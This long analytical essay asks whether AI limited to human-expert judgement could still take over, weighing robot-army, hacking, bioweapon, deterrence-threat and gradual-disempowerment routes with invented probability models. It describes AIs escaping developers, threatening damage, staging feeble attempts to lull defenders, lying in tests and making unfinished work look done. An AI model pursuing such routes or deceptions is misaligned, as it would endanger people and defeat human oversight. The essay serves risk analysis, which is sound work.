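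*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by a RAND scientist who worked on the study, gives the arithmetic behind this caution. Even if all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads went off, some people would probably survive, because humans are numerous and live almost everywhere. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. To kill everyone, an AI would need to have that objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, be skilled enough at persuasion and concealment to get human help without being discovered, and be able to keep operating without people. Gaining control of the physical systems is largely a hacking problem. Persuasion and concealment lack verifiers, but human conspirators have managed both, so these requirements do not obviously include superhuman strategy.

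Making a biological weapon also takes skilled, hands-on laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps with such work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks modelled on a procedure from virus research. One group could use AI chatbots and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the whole procedure, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

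So few participants finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit, and the models were more than a year old by late 2026. The participants were also novices, whereas an AI with stolen money could hire experienced technicians. The trial is therefore more informative about a malicious amateur using a chatbot than about an AI running its own project.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much faith in tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people supposedly learn only by doing. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical syntheses and built a working bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes do without the training that experts consider essential, but not how often, since people who try and fail seldom become case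 studies. Chemistry is also more forgiving than keeping living cells healthy. Whichever side is right about amateurs, the dispute concerns expert skill and access to a laboratory, and neither side's case depends on superhuman strategy.

Laboratory work has a slow verifier, but a weapon's final effect has none until someone uses it. A technician can test a sample, but only a real pandemic would show how the disease spreads against quarantines, closed borders and emergency vaccines.

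### Destroying and ruling

Being able to destroy a country doesn't automatically make it possible to rule it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The comparison is imperfect, because the Americans had few bombs at first and weren't trying to rule the Soviet Union. But weapons can only be used to punish disobedience, and anyone who rules by threat still needs people to run tax offices and repair electrical transformers.

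An AI's own computers would soon fail without the people who keep the power on, so RAND's fourth requirement for extinction, the ability to operate without people, is also a requirement for takeover. Takeover is otherwise less demanding than extinction. Scattered survivors in remote valleys would keep humanity from going extinct but would not regain control, so RAND's calculations about survivors are less reassuring about takeover than they first seem.

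An AI would probably find a weapon more useful for deterring attacks than for forcing a government to surrender. It might threaten great damage if anyone attacked its data centre and ask only to be left alone. A government would give up far less by accepting that demand than by surrendering, so the threat could work with no more than expert skill at bargaining. The AI would then control only its data centre, in a standoff with the government. It would gain lasting control only if it used the time to acquire machines that could do the work it depends on people for.

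Until then, carrying out the threat would destroy the AI too, so defenders would have reason to doubt it, and p would fall. They couldn't be sure, though, because AI systems don't always protect themselves. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack gave up their own runs to help the others. If an AI didn't care about its own survival, its threats would be more convincing and more likely to end in a catastrophe that left nobody in control.

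## Whether research, industry and robots would be enough

An AI could stop depending on human workers if people built machines that could do the workers' jobs and then put the AI in charge of those machines. It wouldn't have to break in anywhere or threaten anyone, and each step would look like ordinary business or national defence.

### An army that people pay for

Ryan Greenblatt, who sorted software tasks by how easily they can be checked, imagines AIs that run all the research and manufacturing for a robot army far stronger than the conventional militaries of early 2026. People would order and pay for the robots. If the AIs later turned on their owners, they would already command the strongest force in the world, unlike the hackers and weapon-makers in the previous section.

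Greenblatt thinks such AIs might still do poor conceptual safety research, meaning work on questions like whether an AI's aims are what they seem. People find it hard to tell good work of this kind from work that merely sounds good. A robot factory is easier to judge, because its owners can see whether the robots walk, carry loads and hit targets. Weakness at hard-to-check work would therefore hinder efforts to find out whether the AIs are trustworthy more than it would hinder the AIs in building an army.

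However, Greenblatt is describing systems much more capable than people in nearly every relevant respect, which the human-level ceiling rules out. His account therefore supports the robot route under that ceiling only if expert judgement is enough for the steps that no test can settle.

A critic who debated this with Greenblatt doubted that the route would work even with very good engineers. Current AIs often make their work look finished when it isn't, and the critic expected the same sloppiness to ruin any complicated real-world plan. The critic compared this to Elizabeth Holmes, who kept up an elaborate deception about her blood-testing company for years but never had a working product. An AI that bought military equipment this way would also be easy for suppliers with their own AIs to cheat.

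Greenblatt replied that it depends on why the work is sloppy. An AI that cannot do better would fail at building an army too. An AI that could do better, but tries only to make its work look good, would work carefully whenever that served its own goals. He thinks today's systems are somewhere between the two. The critic's objection is strong against those systems, but an AI at the ceiling would by assumption buy equipment as well as the best human procurement officer, and human officers equip armies.

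### Designs, suppliers and permission

Five steps in the robot route combine work that a test can check with work that needs judgement. The division in the table is a judgement, since nobody has run such a programme.

| Step | What a test can settle | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing designs | Whether a robot moves, lifts and shoots as specified | Which design will matter against an enemy who adapts |
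| Building factories | Output, defects and cost per robot | Where to build, and how much to spend before demand is clear |
| Managing suppliers | Whether a delivered part meets its specification | Who will still deliver in a crisis, and who is hiding a problem |
| Keeping human permission | Whether the robots pass inspection | What officials fear, and how they will react to an accident |
| Turning on the owners | Whether commands reach the robots in a drill | Whether soldiers, other states and other AIs will fight |

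Designs are harder to check than they look. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay on automated AI research, doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drones would help Ukraine most in its war. He thinks current AI could speed up drone design, but he is highly sceptical that even a much later model could design a superior drone from start to finish without getting advice from the front line or seeing its first prototypes crash. A factory can learn quickly from crashed prototypes. Exercises between robots provide some evidence about which army would win, but the rest comes only from war. Human generals choose weapons under the same uncertainty, so the AI doesn't need to choose better than they do if it can build far more robots than anyone else.

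Managing suppliers takes no more skill than good purchasing managers already have. Building factories doesn't require superhuman skill either, since firms run by people have built very complicated ones.

The route is most likely to fail at getting permission. In one way, permission is easier to get than the secrecy a hacker needs, because the AI would be doing what people asked and would have only its intentions to hide. Years of visible success would also earn it trust. But a cautious government could buy from several developers, keep ammunition under human guard and insist on a way to disable the robots. AIs from different developers would then have to act together. Greenblatt thinks AIs that would each like to take over might have no reason to collude. People could also reward AIs for reporting one another, though he warns that it may be hard to do this without encouraging false reports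 that nobody can judge.

An expert human could handle each step in the table, so robots are a more plausible route than hacking to a takeover without superhuman strategy. The robot route depends heavily on people handing over a great deal of force, and on AI that can do the research and engineering.

### How much AI research is automated

AI companies have gone furthest in automating their own research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, draws on internal work records such as Slack messages. According to Mint, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys the solution without a person. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level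 prompt while a person supervises.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Mint reports a starting point of under 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports 1% in March. The rise is steep either way. "Leads" is misleading, though, because a person still chooses the task and judges the result.

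In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition is based on the length of a task and Anthropic's on the share of work, so the two claims can't be compared. In both cases, people still decide what to work on, and the company making the claim has an interest in the answer.

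In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside review of an Anthropic risk report, METR cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys about AI's effect on their work. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI has automated all of it.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that The Decoder mentions in its account of Anthropic's plans, shows how large such a speed-up might be. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times faster, and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

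1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI did 26% of the work instantly, the whole would go about 1.35 times faster. If it did 90% instantly, the whole would go ten times faster. The formula assumes that each part waits for the others, and it treats these percentages as shares of time, whereas Anthropic's index measures a share of work. It still shows how the last, hardest part can limit the overall speedup. If choosing research directions took a fifth of researchers' time and AI could not help with it, no improvement elsewhere could speed up research more than fivefold.

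Safety research gets a small part of these resources. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. The Business Times reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

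### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Most evidence that AI can do AI research comes from tasks that are scored automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research without an automatic score. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resembles the data the model was built for.

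An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for running the model and separate credit for experiments. Researchers from the original teams then graded the resulting papers as conference submissions, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. The result is impressive as engineering, since nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

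The agents failed because of poor judgement. The persona agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed there, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their model credit. They also had AI reviewers to consult, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents needed to start again with a better design, but they added caveats to their claims instead.

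The AI reviewers had found many of the faults that the human experts found later. If an AI can recognise bad research better than it can produce good research, a developer could use its criticism to train it, and research judgement would begin to have a verifier. Kirgis and colleagues call this difference in ability a generator-verifier gap. They can't tell how accurate the AI reviewers are, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

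Two papers are a small sample. The graders, who co-authored the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. A second system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted one of the same tasks and failed in similar ways, so the failures are less likely to be specific to one model. Some of the co-authors, including Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had already argued that AI would change the world slowly, but they released the reviews and most of the supporting records for others to check.

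The main uncertainty is how much the failures matter. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on raising well-specified scores. If most of it comes from raising scores, agents that can do all the engineering are already close to what a company needs. Robot manufacturing may suit such agents better than research does, because it is easier to tell that a robot has fallen over than that a paper is unoriginal.

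### Whether checkable research could remove the ceiling

The ceiling would matter little in practice if an AI that was superhuman at AI research could build a successor that was superhuman at strategy. Reed argues that this won't happen quickly, because models become good at what they can practise, and for most fields nobody has recorded the practice. The internet has vast amounts of working code, but for most other jobs it has descriptions and advice. He compares training on these to teaching a chess program with commentary and no games.

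A more efficient learner needs fewer examples, but Reed points out that it still needs some. He also doubts that an AI could make its own examples. An AI that invents a test of political skill can't know whether a high score would win an election. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test. Much of the missing information doesn't exist yet, because it consists of how millions of people will respond to an offer. Reed credits this idea to the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises.

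Reed therefore expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at its tests without getting much better at real-world tasks. He calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He admits that he often makes his claims flippantly, and he supports them more with examples than with measurements.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the fullest reply. It accepts that trained networks transfer badly, so one trained on chess can't play Go, but argues that training methods transfer well, since AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. The human brain likewise evolved for hunting on the savanna but can learn string theory. AI researchers inside a data centre would therefore need to find a learning method that uses as few examples as a person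 does, rather than teach a model every job. They would then test whether the method carries over to very different digital tasks, such as accounting software and World of Warcraft.

Once such a learner existed, collecting the examples would not take long. If 1,000 people in each job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience in that job. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the end of the research boom. It is less sure that companies would share the data that gives them their advantage, but it expects many to accept deals in which the resulting AI works only for them.

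Reed anticipated part of this reply. He doubts that AI researchers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. This seems the weaker part of his case, because digital work is already varied and an AI company has some access to real work as well. His case is stronger for the period before the boom. Forethought itself thinks a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, particularly if skills learned by practice continue to transfer poorly. It also expects new techniques to slow the AIs that invent them, because there would be no large body of human textbooks and code to learn them from, but it would be surprised if such effects more than doubled the length of the boom. Nobody has tested any of this at scale, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among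 experts mainly to the lack of strong evidence.

Even if Forethought is right, its argument supports AI reaching human level more convincingly than exceeding it. A learner as efficient as a person, with a person's experience, should end up about as good as a person. Pooling 300 years of bookkeeping experience might make it much better than any bookkeeper, because the work is repetitive and mistakes are easy to spot. There is much less experience to pool from wars and coups, because they are few, differ from one another and are known mostly from written accounts. Superhuman strategy would have to come from better reasoning that carries over from other fields. That may happen, but chess and Go don't establish it, because both games have perfect verifiers.

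Reed's argument is also only partly reassuring about the robot route. If AI can learn most skills only by working in the real economy, companies that want those skills will put it into factories, offices and armies. The need for practice would delay a takeover by machines that people had built, but it would also lead people to give AI the positions that such a takeover requires.

### Power stations, chips and time

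In *The 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2025, Greenblatt describes how an AI might try to end its dependence on human labour. It would escape from its developer, build its own industrial base capable of restoring civilisation, and then kill most people with engineered diseases. He thinks AIs might in principle manage this with only human-level ability, if they were fast and extremely well coordinated.

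The weak point, he says, is that the AI might be left with no way to do physical work. It would need robots, or humans it had won over or enslaved. He had not analysed how quickly the robots could be built, how many of them people would destroy once they suspected an AI, or how much force it would take to deal with the survivors.

People who doubt fast takeovers emphasize that an AI would depend on human workers and supply chains. Power grids could fail within days if their staff disappeared, and robots would run out of spare parts once trade in them stopped. Unless an AI had technology that made long supply chains unnecessary, it would first have to automate much of the economy. The doubters expect even the necessary inventions to take a year or more of physical experiments.

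One thought experiment tests how much an AI would depend on people by supposing that everyone on Earth suddenly dies, leaving an AI as clever as John von Neumann running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. Solar panels work for decades, and chips probably do too. The AI could scavenge more of both from empty houses, run more copies of itself and assemble more robots from parts. It could eventually make its own chips using machines that are slower but simpler to build than the industry's, since it would have no competitors. A sceptic who had expected such an AI to lose power within two weeks conceded that it could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

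But the thought experiment removes the human survivors, who would have their own uses for solar panels and every reason to smash the robots. It also assumes that human-level AI will run on one chip. The true length of the dependence is probably somewhere between the two pictures, and it depends most on how fast robots can multiply. If robots build robots and their number doubles every T years, growing from N to M takes

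T × log₂(M / N)

Growing from 10,000 robots to 10 million takes about ten doublings. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one every three months. These numbers are invented, and a factory can't double its output faster than its slowest supplier can. Nobody knows whether 10 million robots would be enough to keep mines, power stations and chip factories going.

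Dependence on people gives an AI with lasting goals a reason to wait, but waiting is also risky. Greenblatt points out that an AI might attack early because it feared replacement by a newer model with different aims, or because people were learning to detect and correct AIs like it. Defenders therefore have a period in which an attack could do terrible damage but could hardly give the AI lasting control. No dramatic event would mark the end of that period. The best sign of how close it is would be how many steps in making power, chips and robots still need human labor, but people will probably see each newly automated step as good economic news.

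### Handover without a plan

The robot route assumes that the AIs eventually decide to turn on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any such decision. Its starting point is that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers earn about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so firms have to produce what people want. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to educate citizens and grant them rights.

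If AI does the work, these reasons weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to look after its citizens, and it may also have better tools for influencing what they believe. Companies that keep close human oversight would lose to rivals that don't. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but the companies would use their wealth to push policy and public opinion the other way. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be "effectively irreversible".

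In the milder of two outcomes they describe, people stay rich, through share ownership or government payments, but decide less and less. In the harsher one, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford to live.

None of this needs superhuman strategy. An AI manager displaces a human one if it is as good and much cheaper, and the ceiling allows that. Barak and Edelman doubted that a board would follow an AI's plan that nobody could understand, but a board could understand the plans of an AI at the ceiling and might be more willing to let it run the firm. The ceiling would help people only where buyers will pay for someone better than the best human expert. The failures of Andon Labs' shop and café show that AI is not yet a competitive manager, so it has hardly begun to displace human managers.

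Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which criticizes gradual scenarios in general. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People react to what they believe is coming, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Expecting powerful AI might likewise lead to strikes, bans or political movements long before the AI arrives. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička concludes that the future has more branches than the gradual scenarios allow, including reversals and sudden breaks.

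He is persuasive about the smoothness of the slide, but he names mechanisms without estimating their strength and does not show that opposition would succeed. The timing of that opposition seems to matter most. Strikers have power while their labour is needed, and soldiers can refuse orders while there are no robots to replace them. If opposition forms early, people still have bargaining power. If prosperity keeps most of them content until machines do nearly everything, they may have nothing left to withhold. Conflict might also speed up the handover, since governments that fear each other would have reason to automate their armies first.

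### Whether gradual disempowerment is a takeover

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and not defined by any single event. It could still be a takeover, because a takeover doesn't require a plan or a leader.

If a few people own the AIs and can still direct them, the outcome is closer to a coup than to an AI takeover, however bad it is for everyone else. The milder outcome, like any passive loss of control, becomes a takeover only if people try to take decisions back and can't. Kulveit and colleagues would call it a catastrophe even if people never tried, because humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources to its own ends.

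Whether the loss of control is permanent would then depend on what stops people from taking power back. Robots that obey AI systems could stop them by force. Dependence on AIs could also stop them, if shutting down the AIs meant shutting down the food supply and nobody remembered how to run it by hand. Rivalry between countries is harder to classify. Each country might want to withdraw power from its AIs but refuse to go first, for fear of the others. Countries could reverse this by acting together, so it falls short of a takeover while an agreement remains possible. But the longer it lasts, the more work they will have handed over to AIs, and the more likely it is that an agreement would come too late.

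## How much a lasting ceiling would lower the risk

A planned takeover needs an AI that makes an attempt, and the attempt has to succeed. If A is the chance that some AI tries and S is the chance of success once it has tried, the risk is

A × S

This formula doesn't cover a slide into dependence that no AI planned. The ceiling lowers S wherever superhuman strategy or persuasion would have helped. It could raise or lower A. Worse odds may discourage an AI from trying, but an AI with only expert judgement may also overrate its odds. And people whose AI advisers are no better than human experts may do a worse job of giving AI systems safe aims.

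### Three routes with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI without the ceiling has three routes to takeover and that each would have a 50% chance of success. The first depends on winning over powerful people, and the ceiling cuts its chance by 90%, to 5%. The second depends mostly on hacking, with some bargaining at the end, and the ceiling cuts its chance by 40%, to 30%. In the third, the AI turns robots against the owners who built and armed them, and the ceiling cuts the route's chance by only 5%, to 47.5%.

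If circumstances fix the route at random, perhaps because the AI has to use whatever access it happens to get, the average chance of success falls from 50% to 27.5%. That is a cut of 45%. If the AI can try all three routes, and failure on one does not affect the others, it fails only when every route fails. Its chance of success is then

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5% without the ceiling

1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.525 = 65.1% with the ceiling

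This is a cut of 26%. If the AI gets one attempt and picks its best route, the risk falls from 50% to 47.5%, a cut of only 5%.

The ceiling does the same damage to each route in all these cases, so the benefit depends on how easily the AI can replace one route with another. Most real cases would probably lie somewhere in between. If the AI can pick its best route with probability s, and otherwise has to take one at random, the cut is

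45% × (1 − s) + 5% × s

An AI that is free to choose half the time would face a cut of 25%.

The calculation for three independent tries favours the AI. A failed attempt to win over a minister could expose it, and people would then guard the data centres and robots more closely. The AI has something like three tries if it can fail quietly, but it has to pick a single route if it would lose everything at the first failure.

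Switching routes also gets easier as people hand over more work. An AI can't use a robot army until somebody has built one, and until then a limit on persuasion would hinder it badly because it needs people's help. Once the robots exist, the same limit might hardly matter, so the protection could shrink over time even if the ceiling never moved.

### When an attempt looks worthwhile to an AI

Estimating A requires some idea of when an AI would want to try to seize power. Carlsmith returned to this question after his 2021 report in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, and refined his answer in a later essay. He sorts the conditions into three groups. The AI must be able to make plans and stick to them, and its planning must include the option of seizing power. It must care about results in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. And the attempt must look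 better to it than the alternatives. He thinks AIs will probably meet the first two groups of conditions by default, because companies want AI that can run projects and firms. Neither group requires superhuman skill, so the ceiling would not prevent an AI from meeting them.

The ceiling matters most for the third group. For this group, Carlsmith considers the AI's chance of success, how much it values the power it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how much it dislikes failing, and how satisfied it would be if it didn't try. He gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks her odds are about even, and she would have to lie and then live on the run. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present life as well as how much she wants the money.

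In simplified form, the AI tries if

p × (G − I) + (1 − p) × F > B

where p is its own estimate of its chance of success, G is the value it places on the power, I is the cost to it of what it must do on the way, F is the value of having tried and failed, and B is the value of its best peaceful alternative. The attempt becomes worthwhile once p exceeds

(B − F) / (G − I − F)

Suppose that success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and good behaviour 40, and that it has no inhibitions. It will try whenever it thinks its odds are better than 40%. Every route in the example passes this test without the ceiling, but only the robot route passes with it. If circumstances fix the route at random and the AI judges its odds correctly, the ceiling means it will try only a third of the time, and the overall risk falls from 50% to 15.8%. This is a 68% cut, compared with 45% earlier, because the ceiling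 now prevents some attempts. But an AI that can pick its best route still tries, and the cut stays at 5%.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic case for expecting AI takeover assumes an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure and can work around its inhibitions. If it dislikes lying, for example, it can find a route that involves nothing it counts as a lie. Even a slight preference for power would then be enough to motivate a takeover. If takeover is difficult, or only a few routes are open, the details of the AI's motives matter much more.

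The ceiling would make takeover harder and close some routes, so it could make ordinary safety training more effective. If the robot route were the only good one left, a strong but imperfectly instilled aversion to turning weapons on people might block it. Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI safety pay too little attention to combining limits on an AI's options with partial shaping of its motives. He points out that societies prevent crime in the same way, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

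A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* is more pessimistic and expects the values of misaligned AIs to barely overlap with ours, so that even the best peaceful alternative would be worth close to nothing to them. In the formula, B would then be about equal to F, and the AI would attempt a takeover at almost any odds. The ceiling would still lower S but would not deter such an AI. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon could be in much the same position, because behaving well would not protect what it cares about. So the ceiling can deter only AIs that have something to lose. People can influence this somewhat by offering AI systems better peaceful options.

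### What defenders lose

A ceiling would also limit the AI systems that help people, including those that help with alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the aims that people intend.

Lee expected long-range judgement to lag because it takes years to evaluate. He thought people would have a better chance of controlling an AI that was a good engineer but a bad strategist. With a lot of luck, a controlled AI with superhuman engineering skill might help them invent alignment ideas. But he didn't consider such an AI safe. If it could engineer self-replicating machines, he wrote, roughly chatbot-level strategy might be enough for a takeover.

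The loss would affect some defences more than others. Carlsmith distinguishes option control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation control, which shapes what it wants. Option control includes searching code for hidden back doors and judging whether a proposed action looks dangerous. He says these jobs don't seem to need especially long-range planning, and many of them have verifiers. Motivation control is harder to check, because an AI with bad aims can behave well while people are watching. The ceiling would therefore hold back motivation control, which lowers A, more than option control, which lowers S.

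Policy and strategic advice would suffer too. One proposal is to make AI a better strategist as a safety measure. A sufficiently competent AI might recognise that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous while nobody knows how to align the result, and might help people arrange a pause. Strategy, like philosophy, gives little feedback, but it may be easier to train than philosophy because the goal is clearer and AI can start with smaller problems. The proposal works only if the AI already has good aims, and its proponent acknowledges that the same training would help a hostile AI take over.

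Critics of the proposal doubt that a lack of good advice is the problem. Many competent people already recommend slowing down, but they cannot get the whole world to agree. AI advisers might have more influence, particularly if rivals trusted the same impartial advice. An AI at the ceiling could give advice as good as the best human expert's, which seems enough to recommend caution. The ceiling would stop it from proposing any arrangement between rivals that no human expert would think of, though nobody knows whether such an arrangement exists.

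Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives the most detailed account of how good AI would have to be to take over safety work. Deferring here means letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. The AIs must not secretly work against people, and they must be wise and competent at work that nobody can easily check, including conceptual research and decisions under great uncertainty.

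Redwood Research thinks AIs at the level of top human experts are a reasonable target for this work. It would rather not start with qualitatively better AIs, because smarter systems are harder to align. Expert-level AIs might run more than 30 times faster than people. Experts disagree strongly about AI risk today, which might suggest that their judgement isn't good enough. Redwood Research replies that poor choices within the range of thoughtful experts might make the work about five times slower, but wouldn't greatly increase the danger if the AIs had a moderate amount of time.

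If this is right, a ceiling at expert level would do defenders little harm when they first hand over safety work, but it might harm them later. Redwood Research expects the first trusted AIs to improve the wisdom and alignment of the next ones, so that small flaws get corrected over several generations. A lasting ceiling would stop this improvement at expert level, while skills with good verifiers, such as hacking and engineering, kept growing. People would then have to rely on advisers whose judgement had stopped improving to align systems that were increasingly powerful in some fields.

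Hostile AIs would face a similar problem. An AI that wanted to build a more capable successor would have to give it the right aims, and Redwood Research notes that even an AI that had taken over might be unable to do the research this requires. The ceiling could therefore make a hostile AI reluctant to improve itself, although it could still run more copies of itself.

### How large the loss would have to be

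The loss to defenders raises the risk that remains after the ceiling has made routes harder. If the ceiling cuts the risk by a fraction c, the remaining risk has to rise by

c / (1 − c)

to bring the total back to where it started. The table applies this to the three invented routes. Its last column assumes that an AI without the ceiling would have a 20% chance of making an attempt, and gives the chance at which the benefit of the ceiling would disappear.

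| How the AI gets its route | Success without ceiling | Success with ceiling | Cut in risk | Rise in remaining risk that cancels the cut | Chance of an attempt that cancels the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances fix it at random | 50% | 27.5% | 45% | 82% | 36% |
| It tries all three independently | 87.5% | 65.1% | 26% | 34% | 27% |
| It picks the best one | 50% | 47.5% | 5% | 5% | 21% |

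When the AI can pick its best route, poorer alignment research would need to raise the chance of an attempt only from 20% to 21% for the ceiling to do more harm than good. When circumstances fix the route, the chance would have to rise to 36%, which is a large change if defenders still have a great many AI advisers as good as the best human experts. A ceiling would therefore probably reduce the risk if AIs have few routes, and might increase it if they have many.

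How much a ceiling would lower the odds that AIs manage the risks is unknown, and it is the least certain part of this calculation. Redwood Research guesses that those odds would be better than 90% if people handed safety work over to AIs well, with perhaps a month's lead over other dangers. But it puts a question mark beside the figure, and its plan assumes that the AIs will keep getting wiser.

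### Clumsy early attempts

The p in the formula is the AI's own estimate, and the AI has no verifier for it before acting. Under the ceiling, that estimate would be no better than a human expert's, so some attempts would probably come too early.

In one toy model, a premature strike is very likely if there are many hostile AIs. Each of 1,000 AIs estimates how long it needs to prepare. The correct answer is ten years, and the estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The AI with the lowest estimate strikes first, after about three and a half years on average. With ten AIs, the first strike comes after about seven years. But copies of the same system would make similar mistakes. If the errors of all 1,000 had a correlation of 0.9, the first strike would come after about eight years on average, and the whole group might be too early or too late.

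A failed attempt could serve as a warning shot, an event that alerts people to a danger while they can still respond. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* describes a hypothetical AI, about as smart as a very smart politician, that escapes and takes over North Korea before anyone stops it. The post argues that such events are unlikely because only a narrow range of ability separates an AI too stupid to frighten people from one too smart to fail, and AIs within this range would probably know it and wait.

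A lasting ceiling weakens this argument. An AI's technical skills could pass quickly through the dangerous range while its judgement stayed at expert level, so for many years it might be able to do great damage but unable to count on winning. It would also have less to gain by waiting, since its strategic skill would not improve. But people might put it in charge of more machines, which could still give a patient AI good reason to wait.

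People also have to learn from the warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, published in 2026, sets out conditions for an effective one. It has to come early enough and be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a suitable policy has to be ready. COVID-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people, but societies have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. When hackers attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, it shut its pipeline, and the queues for petrol made a strong impression although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. Attacks that cut off power in Ukraine for a few hours were technically more sophisticated but made little impression outside the security community.

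The post concludes that quite possibly no warning shot will produce an adequate response. It supports an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, so it may be biased against waiting for a warning shot. It analyses pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure, but leaves AI systems that act on their own for future work. A failed takeover by such a system would probably meet some of the conditions better. It would be harder than a pandemic to blame on something other than AI, and it would give people a stronger reason to oppose AI than a new weapon that protects their own soldiers. But it might not come early enough.

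Warning signs from AI have so far drawn a mixed response. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of a book that predicts human extinction from superintelligent AI, recalls that in about 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and the world's response has been far weaker than those people expected. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had more effect. *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a column in The Star, says that the attack and similar incidents had made its writer think more about the dangers of AI, and that Anthropic was alarmed enough to carry out its own review.

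But OpenAI had learned little from the smaller warnings before the attack, because each looked like an isolated fault with its own fix. A failed takeover attempt might look the same if it were small enough.

What people could learn from a failed takeover would also depend on why the AI attempted it. On Carlsmith's account, an AI might try despite poor odds because it overestimated them, or because it had so little to lose that it accepted them. If an overconfident AI failed, people might conclude that AIs are bad at takeover, when the next one might judge its chances better. People would learn from a desperate AI's failure that some AIs have dangerous aims, but they would learn little about patient AIs with more to lose. An AI could also stage a feeble attempt to make people relax, a trick that human spies could manage.

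Early attempts could also succeed or kill many people. Suppose that a clumsy attempt has a 5% chance of success, and that without any warning the later risk of takeover is 40%. If the failed attempt frightens people into halving the later risk, the total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24%

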